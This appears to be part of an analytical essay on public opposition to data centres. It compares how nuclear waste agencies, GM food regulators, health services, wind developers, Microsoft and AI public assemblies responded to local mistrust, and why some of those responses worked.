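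Pollsters disagree even about which local harms matter most. In Milltown's survey, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills, while the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people cared more about how a data centre would affect life in their community.

Masley and the Virginia researchers agree that Americans like warehouses but disagree about what this shows. Masley takes it as evidence that people don't oppose buildings out of hostility to big technology companies, while Cole takes it as evidence that people now see the builders of AI as worse villains than Amazon. The two also rely on different kinds of answer. People talk about water and power when asked an open question about their reasons, as they did in the institute's own earlier survey, where those were the most common words, but they express distrust when asked to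 rate the developer. Few people would say they think the company is lying when a pollster asks what is wrong with a building.

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* goes further than Cole and treats most stated reasons as secondary. It argues that people dislike AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then adopt a practical objection. As evidence, it notes that data centres now poll worse than coal plants, which poison people nearby. It also reports that arguments about costs and benefits win over only a few per cent of opponents. But the theory that people's stated reasons hide their real motive is hard to disprove. The man in the British wind industry who took questions about birds to be worries about house prices made the same assumption.

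Two surveys test the dispute without relying on people's own explanations, and their results point in opposite directions. The think tank ITIF, which generally favours technological growth, and the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 adults about building more data centres in America. In ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* (2026), majorities supported data centres for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was training AI models. Masley could reply that people think AI uses more electricity, but that doesn't explain why the same survey found offices for an AI laboratory less popular than data centres for banking, since working on AI doesn't make an office noisier. Masley noted that an "AI data center" does worse in Heatmap's poll than a traditional one.

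Annenberg's results support Masley's view. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). The heaviest AI users were also almost as likely to oppose a data centre near them (60%) as people who never used AI (64%). Dislike of AI therefore can't explain why opposition rose so quickly, though it may partly explain why it was already high. News about bills, local campaigns and the number of new proposals are more likely causes of the rise.

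Bell and colleagues thought that money would win over a NIMBY but not somebody attached to a place or opposed on principle. In June, UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 2,600 people who did not support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate, paid to every resident, would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, rising to $50,000 among the richest households, while 22% would accept only more than $1 million. By Bell and colleagues' reasoning, that 22% are not NIMBYs. The rest are harder to classify, because a person who expects higher electricity bills and asks for compensation is no more selfish than a company that expects a profit.

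If Masley is right, a company that pays for its own grid connections and builds quietly should meet much less resistance. If distrust is the main obstacle, residents won't believe a company that promises to do so. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom the LessWrong essay quotes, kept hearing "I don't believe them" in conversations about data centres, whether the subject was water-saving cooling, tax payments or new jobs. A legally binding agreement, unlike a promise, might satisfy both kinds of opponent.

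### How to measure the effect of a label

These surveys did not measure how people react to being called "doomers" or "Luddites", and the experiments on insulting articles and the phrase "conspiracy theory" did not test those labels either. The claim that such labels reduce public support for AI companies and the claim that they are harmless therefore both rely on analogy.

The Virginia design would need little change to test it. Researchers would first record people's views on data centres and then, a week or two later, randomly assign them to read one of four versions of a company's statement about a proposed site. Two versions would call the objectors "Luddites" and two would call them "residents". Within each pair, one version would answer the main objection, perhaps by guaranteeing that bills won't rise, and the other would ignore it. Researchers could then separate anger at the word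 from anger at the lack of an answer, which most real disputes combine. A parallel experiment about the dangers of AI would use "doomers" instead of "Luddites".

In the Hungarian experiment, ridicule had an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, the study would need about 400 people in each, according to a rule of thumb that divides 16 by the square of the effect size. The Virginia sample of 809 would be just large enough to compare everyone who read the label with everyone who didn't.

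But the claim about dismissive framing is also about who reacts to it. Suppose half the participants already opposed data centres, and the label hardened their views by 0.2 standard deviations more than it moved the other half's. Detecting that difference would take about four times as many people, roughly 3,200, because each half gives a noisier estimate and the comparison combines the errors of both.

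Varying the speaker would show whether "Luddite" does more harm coming from a trusted company or a distrusted one, since the theories conflict on this. Researchers should also let participants act, for example by sending a signed comment to a real planning board, and ask for their private opinion. If the label reduced signed comments but left private opposition unchanged, it would have silenced people without persuading them. A second interview a month later would show whether either effect lasted.

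No experiment of this kind could reproduce years of hearing the same insult from a president. To measure that effect, pollsters would need to interview the same people regularly and wait for a remark like Trump's "hoax" posts. Danish researchers happened to be running daily surveys when Mette Frederiksen blamed the unvaccinated. Pollsters would also have to ask who had heard the remark. Trump's supporters are more likely than other people to read his posts, so only a comparison of each person's answers before and after could separate the effect of the remark from the effect of the audience's politics.

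## What happened when industries and governments changed their approach

Companies and governments seldom change only their tone, so these cases have to be sorted by whether information, power or money also changed. Changes in who held power seem to have mattered most in the search for places to bury nuclear waste.

### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

In the late 1970s Swedish nuclear utilities began drilling test holes to find rock that could isolate used reactor fuel for at least 100,000 years. Their waste company, now called SKB, did not ask residents for consent. At Kynnefjäll, in western Sweden, local people guarded the site day and night for almost twenty years, starting in 1980. In 1985 police removed protesters from a site at Almunge, near Uppsala, and SKB soon stopped drilling without residents' consent.

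In 1992 SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, wrote to every municipality in the country to ask whether any would like it to study their area as a possible repository site, with no commitment on either side. Two northern towns, Storuman and Malå, agreed to a study but voted against going further in referendums, and SKB left both. It then turned to municipalities with nuclear plants or close to them. Tierp's council narrowly refused test drilling, but Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which each had a nuclear power station, accepted it. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar.

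Swedish law already let a municipality veto a repository, though the government could override the veto in narrow circumstances. SKB began to stop when a town refused a study as well. A national fund that the utilities pay into gave the municipalities money to hire their own experts, and later supported environmental groups too. SKB also agreed to spend up to two billion kronor on local development in the two finalist towns. Three-quarters was for the town that did not get the repository, so the money can't have been simply a bribe to accept the waste.

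Paying critics to take part slowed SKB down. Researchers in Stockholm argued that its copper canisters would corrode faster than it claimed, and environmental groups took up the point. In 2018 a court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB had dealt with the doubts. SKB, which might once have dismissed the objection, produced more evidence. Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in favour in 2020, and the government approved the project in 2022.

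Finland gave its municipalities a veto that nobody could override. The council of Eurajoki, which had opposed a nuclear waste repository in earlier years, voted for one in January 2000 by 20 to 7. Parliament agreed the next year by 159 to 3. The waste company, Posiva, also rented a manor house from the town and lent it money for a home for elderly people.

The United States took power away instead. In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several sites and planned for two repositories, one of them probably in the east. Eastern politicians objected, and in 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. Nevadans called this the "Screw Nevada" bill. The governor could veto the site, but Congress could override him by a simple majority, and did so in 2002. Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and the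 Senate until the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion.

In 1998 a Canadian federal panel concluded that burying nuclear waste looked technically safe but lacked broad public support. The waste producers' Nuclear Waste Management Organization then invited communities to volunteer as hosts, and 22 came forward. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community, each voted that it was willing to proceed.

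| Country | Who could refuse | Status of the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | The municipality, with no override | Built; Posiva applied for an operating licence in 2021 and began a trial run without real fuel in 2024 |
| Sweden | The municipality, with a narrow exception | SKB broke ground in January 2025 and expects to bury fuel from the late 2030s |
| Canada | The town and the Indigenous nation | Site chosen in 2024; reviews come next, with opening planned for the 2040s |
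| United States | The state, subject to Congress | No licensing money since about 2011; the fuel stays mostly at power stations |

The veto may mainly have steered SKB to people who were already comfortable with nuclear power, rather than producing consent. Both of the towns that said yes in Sweden and Finland already had reactors, and many residents worked at them. The two Swedish towns that volunteered but had no nuclear industry voted no. People in the Nordic countries also tend to trust their governments more than Americans do.

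When communities have a right to refuse, some will use it. In 2013 two borough councils in Cumbria, home of the Sellafield plant, wanted to continue a British search for a nuclear waste site, but the county council stopped it. In Nevada, officials in the county that contains Yucca Mountain favoured the project for years while the state opposed it. Someone also has to decide who counts as a host. The organisation choosing Canada's site treated Ignace, about 40 km away, as a host but not Eagle Lake First Nation, which went to court over its exclusion.

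Still, the veto explains why the dispute ended in Storuman and Malå but not in Nevada, which trust and jobs do not explain. SKB left the two towns when they refused. After Nevada refused, its politicians spent the next eight years looking for other ways to win, and courtesy alone would hardly have satisfied them.

### A label in Vermont

Monsanto's critics had complained that shoppers could not recognise GM food. In July 2016 the US state of Vermont began requiring companies to print "produced with genetic engineering", or similar words, on packaged GM food. Many scientific organisations had opposed such labels, partly because they feared that shoppers would read them as a warning. The Austrian experiments on mobile phone masts had given some support to that fear. The law changed only the information on the packet. Nobody apologised, and the law did not require companies to change their ingredients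 in response to critics' arguments.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared Vermont with the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared, using 7,871 answers from five rounds of surveys. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the rest of the country from the change in Vermont, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all Americans equally. Average opposition on a five-point scale fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose from 3.23 to 3.27 elsewhere, a difference of about 0.28 points between the two changes.

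The study became known for a larger figure, a 19% fall in opposition. This comes from a model that lets Vermont and the other states follow separate trends over time, which doubles the estimated effect to 0.59 points. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so the model effectively compares actual opposition there with what it would have been if the rise had continued. Kolodinsky and Lusk got 19% by dividing 0.59 by 3.08, the predicted level after labelling.

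Their averages for each round give a less tidy picture.

| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of the US: concern | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap was almost the same as it had been three years earlier, before Vermont passed the law. Most of the measured effect comes from a peak just before the labels appeared and a dip just after. Publicity about the coming law may have caused the peak, which would then have faded even without labels.

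The two groups were also surveyed differently. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported GM ingredients in the food supply, while people elsewhere answered online and said how worried they were about GM food as a health hazard. The method still works if answers to the two questions would otherwise have moved in parallel, but nobody can check that.

The study is good evidence that the labels did not frighten people, since opposition never rose above its earlier level, but much weaker evidence that they won people over. Kolodinsky and Lusk think labels may give shoppers a sense of control, but they do not settle on a cause. In a Purdue University article by Wallheimer, Lusk also suggested that people saw the labels on brands they already liked and decided the ingredients must be all right. If so, the trust came from the brands, and the same label might not help a company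 people disliked.

### Ireland's HPV vaccine

Ireland's experience is some evidence against the view that officials must always be polite. In 2010 it began offering schoolgirls a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and by the 2014–15 school year about 87% were getting it. In 2015 parents who believed the vaccine had made their daughters chronically ill formed a group called REGRET, and a television documentary told their story that December. By 2016–17 uptake had fallen to about 51%.

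The health service then changed how it dealt with parents. It rewrote its leaflets around parents' questions, trained nurses and doctors to answer them, replied to rumours on social media and formed an alliance of medical, women's and children's organisations. The campaign's best-known advocate was Laura Brennan, a woman in her twenties with terminal cervical cancer, who volunteered to help and spoke about her illness until she died in 2019. Uptake rose to about 62% in 2017–18 and 70% a year later, and kept rising.

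Officials were still harsh towards the campaigners. In 2017 the health minister, Simon Harris, told people who wanted to give medical advice to become doctors or get out of the way. The head of the health service accused campaigners of "emotional terrorism". Uptake began to recover within weeks, when schools offered the first doses that autumn.

The harsh words therefore didn't prevent the recovery, but it's harder to say whether they contributed to it, because Ireland improved its information, found a persuasive advocate and insulted its critics at almost the same time, and it had no comparison group. In April 2018 Irish people also learned that the national screening programme had failed to tell women with cervical cancer about errors in their earlier tests, and the scandal kept the disease in the news for months. That might explain some of the rise in 2018–19, but the first improvement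 came before the scandal.

Harris aimed his remarks at a small group of committed opponents, while nurses and Brennan spoke to hesitant parents. The two audiences overlap less than officials sometimes assume, and parents who were merely worried had little reason to feel insulted. REGRET's members had more reason, because their daughters were ill, whatever the cause. The uptake figures don't measure whether those members became more bitter.

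Japan responded more softly to similar reports. In June 2013, two months after adding the HPV vaccine to its routine programme, the health ministry stopped actively recommending it while experts investigated. Uptake among girls of the target age fell from around 70% to below 1%, and the ministry did not resume its recommendation until 2022. The ministry did not insult its critics, but suspending its recommendation made the vaccine look dangerous. News coverage of the girls in the reports would have reduced uptake anyway, but such a large and lasting fall is hard to explain without the ministry's decision.

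### Owning the turbines

In the 1970s many Danes who campaigned against nuclear power also began building windmills. Neighbours formed partnerships, bought a turbine together and sold the electricity, and the state helped with subsidies and tax breaks. Early rules reserved the shares for people who lived nearby. By around 2000 well over 100,000 Danish households owned part of a turbine. This arrangement gave the owners both income and control over the site, and they could see the turbines from their homes.

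The Middelgrunden wind farm, off Copenhagen, has 20 turbines, half of which belong to a co-operative with more than 8,000 members. The planners originally wanted 27 turbines in three rows, but people objected to how that would look, and after a public hearing the planners settled on a single curved line. The wind farm opened in 2000 and has been popular since.

But Danes' enthusiasm for turbines on land did not last. From the late 1990s the government relaxed the ownership rules and cut the subsidies, and commercial developers replaced small turbines with fewer and much taller ones. Local protests grew. In 2009 the government tried to restore local ownership by requiring developers to offer at least 20% of the shares to people living within 4.5 km. This worked poorly, and Danish researchers who interviewed residents near new projects reported in 2020 that many regarded the share offers and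 other payments as bribes. That year the government replaced the share offers with a yearly payment to neighbours.

Share ownership had different results depending on who started it. People who had set up a partnership saw their shares as a reward for their own work. When a developer arrived with a finished plan and a share offer, residents suspected that it was buying their silence. The comparison has obvious flaws, because the later turbines were also bigger and people who join a co-operative already like wind power. It still fits Bell and colleagues' doubt that money would win over place-protectors.

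### Microsoft's promises to towns

On 13 January 2026 Microsoft became the first large AI company to answer the opposition to data centres with a detailed plan. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) contains five promises:

- The company will pay enough for electricity that its data centres don't raise other people's bills.
- It will use less water and return more than it takes to the same local water districts.
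- It will train local people for construction and operating jobs.
- It won't ask towns to cut its property taxes.
- It will pay for AI training and support local charities.

Microsoft treated worries about bills and water as reasonable, whereas Trump had said that towns without data centres were choosing poverty. The company called it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity. Most of the plan concerned money, but it also included some new information, such as water-use figures for each region. It gave towns no powers beyond the zoning laws they already had.

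Microsoft's model was Quincy, a farming town in Washington state where it has built more than twenty data centres since 2008. Microsoft says the share of residents in poverty fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and that the county's property tax revenue tripled over two decades. The company was still showcasing the town in CBS News' *Microsoft data center in Washington state brings "a kind of boom"*, published in November. Quincy does seem to have gained a great deal, but poverty also fell across the United States in those years. And a small town that received twenty data centres before people were angry about AI can't show how a town offered one today will fare.

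Critics doubted Microsoft's promises from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company would achieve its goals. The environmental group Stand.earth (2026) called the plan a sales pitch to "just trust us". In Wisconsin, however, Microsoft was backing a special electricity rate that would charge very large customers the full cost of serving them. Because regulators enforce such a rate, residents can rely on it even if they don't trust Microsoft.

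In March the company went further and stopped asking local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements, which had kept officials from telling residents which company wanted to build. Microsoft's *Putting communities first* (2026) presents this as a step towards openness. Critics approved but remained wary, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft’s pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026). Clint Moses, a Republican state legislator, said the company had realised that it was "not a successful formula when you come into a community under darkness", but he still wanted a law against such agreements.

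Companies can face complaints about secrecy even when they haven't signed a nondisclosure agreement. In 2025 Microsoft dropped plans for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after fierce opposition. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that residents complained about secrecy as well as bills, though Microsoft had not signed such an agreement there.

Microsoft's other actions made the promises harder to believe. GeekWire reported that the company publicly opposed a Washington state bill that would have restricted data centres' environmental impact. Paullin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Clean Energy Reversal Collides With Virginia’s Climate Goals* that by June it was retreating from an important climate promise in Virginia. In Indiana, church groups asked Microsoft to put 1% of its data centre costs into a legally binding community fund. Months later they had no answer, Barrientos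 reported in *Microsoft Silent After Church Groups Seek 1% of Data Center Costs*.

Lowell Township, Michigan, is a useful test because Microsoft arrived there after making its promises. In March, Microsoft (2026) held an open house on its proposed $1 billion campus and told residents it would consult the community before applying to rezone the land. In May, Michigan Public (2026) quoted a township trustee, Andy Vander Ziel, who said he was no expert and wanted a committee to bring in people who were. Microsoft responded that it would "listen and refine" its application.

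Listening did not calm the township, and residents' anger shifted to their own representatives. Meyer (2026) reported in *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances* that in June a county commission approved the wording of seven petitions to remove three township officials. By 16 November, an advisory committee had drafted nearly 30 pages of conditions that any data centre developer would have to meet, Meyer (2026) reported in *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*. If the township adopts these rules, they will bind Microsoft, unlike the company's own promises.

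Figueroa Nogueira (2026) reported in August, in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*, that many other Michigan town leaders said they couldn't stop data centres from moving in, while residents struggled to get recall votes onto the ballot. Swedish towns could let SKB study their rock because they knew they could still say no later. A Michigan town has no such assurance, so it has good reason to resist a developer from the first meeting.

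Opposition to nearby data centres kept rising steeply nationwide after January, so Microsoft's plan did not reverse the trend, though it may have slowed the rise in some towns. Ten months is a short time, and one company's promises can't reassure people about other companies' data centres. In October, with the midterm elections approaching, Google, Amazon and Meta joined Microsoft in promising towns more money or less secrecy. Sam Burleigh, a campaigner in rural Pennsylvania, called the commitments "propaganda", according to Huamani (2026), in *'It's impossible to build without them'*.

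### Wynne's objection to dialogue

Burleigh's reaction fits a criticism that Brian Wynne made in 2006. After the House of Lords abandoned the deficit model in 2000, British and European institutions set up consultations, panels and debates to restore public trust in science. Wynne argued that this aim repeated the deficit model's mistake, because an institution that consults people to regain their trust has already decided that their mistrust is the problem, and it leaves its own conduct off the agenda.

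Wynne's best evidence is a plan for science that the British government published in 2004. The government wanted early debates so that new technologies would not be "held back by public scepticism". The debates were to cover ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts, but not who wanted the technology, for what purpose, or whether a different version might serve people better. Citizens could therefore only accept or refuse what scientists and companies had already decided to develop.

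As in the focus groups on GM crops, people expected surprises and did not demand certainty. Wynne wrote that they wanted institutions to have an accountable plan for surprises and to let the public discuss the purposes behind the research. He compared the official dialogues to a performance in which the musicians hit the right notes but the music never appears.

Toomey and Elliott similarly argue in *Does science communication have its goals wrong?* that many scientists today who reject the deficit model still assume everybody will end up agreeing with them if they listen humbly enough. Toomey and Elliott want science communication to help people use science for their own purposes instead of trying to persuade them. That goal is attractive for a museum or a university, but less helpful to a health minister who has to raise vaccination rates before an epidemic or a utility that has to bury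 nuclear waste.

Wynne's argument has its own weakness, because almost any result is compatible with it. If a dialogue produces trust, a critic can say that the organisers manipulated people, and if it doesn't, the critic can say that they were insincere. Wynne also declined to describe the institutions he would prefer. However, his argument does suggest a question that has a definite answer, which is whether anything people said could have changed what the organisers did. In SKB's talks with Swedish towns it could, since SKB left when towns refused. Microsoft's consultation in Lowell could change the design, and perhaps the outcome if the township's rules are strict, but its purpose was never open to discussion.

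### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, while deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially, British ministers paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?" under an independent board. The organisers began with workshops where ordinary people, not officials, chose the questions. Over six weeks the public held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires.

Most participants were hostile to GM crops, and more than half of the questionnaire respondents opposed ever growing them in Britain. Many participants also suspected that the government had already made up its mind. Because the board knew that campaigners were more likely than other people to attend, it also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue, gave them material to read and brought them together twice, two weeks apart. They came to see more benefits for medicine and for poor countries,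 but overall their doubts about GM crops hardened as they learned more.

Supporters of GM crops were partly right to complain that activists had captured the debate. An independent survey that summer found that about 36% of the British public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% had no clear view. The meetings had overstated the strength of opposition, but opponents did outnumber supporters. Activists can't explain why doubts grew in the small groups, because the people in them came from outside the dispute. However, discussing any subject for two weeks may make people more cautious about it.

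In March 2004 the British government announced that it would judge each GM crop by the scientific evidence rather than ban or approve them all. In its field trials, the management of GM beet and oilseed rape had harmed wildlife, while GM maize had been better for wildlife than the ordinary crop. The government therefore refused the beet and oilseed rape and agreed in principle to the maize. Within weeks Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it, complaining that the government's conditions would make it unprofitable. British farmers have grown no GM crop commercially since.

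This supports Wynne on the main point. Participants had asked who needed the crops and who would control them, and ministers answered with evidence about weeds and insects. But the debate was more than an empty ritual, because the public chose the questions, the board published unwelcome findings, and ministers took the public's mistrust into account when they set conditions for the maize. The debate did not restore trust, but it did not create the opposition either, which had been strong since 1998. Ministers who hoped that respectful discussion would win people over were wrong to expect this, since an honest debate has to allow for the public to go on disagreeing.

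### Assemblies on AI

AI companies and governments have since tried consulting the public about AI, but most of these consultations leave them free to ignore the answer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and found it less biased than one trained on the company's own rules, and just as capable. Anthropic did not release the model, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its products.

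Meta held a forum the same year with researchers at Stanford University, where about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In early 2024 Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to advise the European Union on AI. Nobody had promised to follow either group's conclusions. Participants in such events often say they enjoyed them and learned a lot, but this is little evidence about the many people who did not take part.

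Taiwan came closest to acting on what people decided. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and assembled 447 people online to discuss scam adverts that use AI to imitate celebrities. Participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for adverts and to share liability for the losses. Parliament passed a law with similar requirements that July. The assembly had no legal power over parliament, and scam adverts have few defenders, so the law might have passed anyway. A harder test would be an assembly on whether to build a particular AI system, where the developer had agreed in advance to accept a decision against it.
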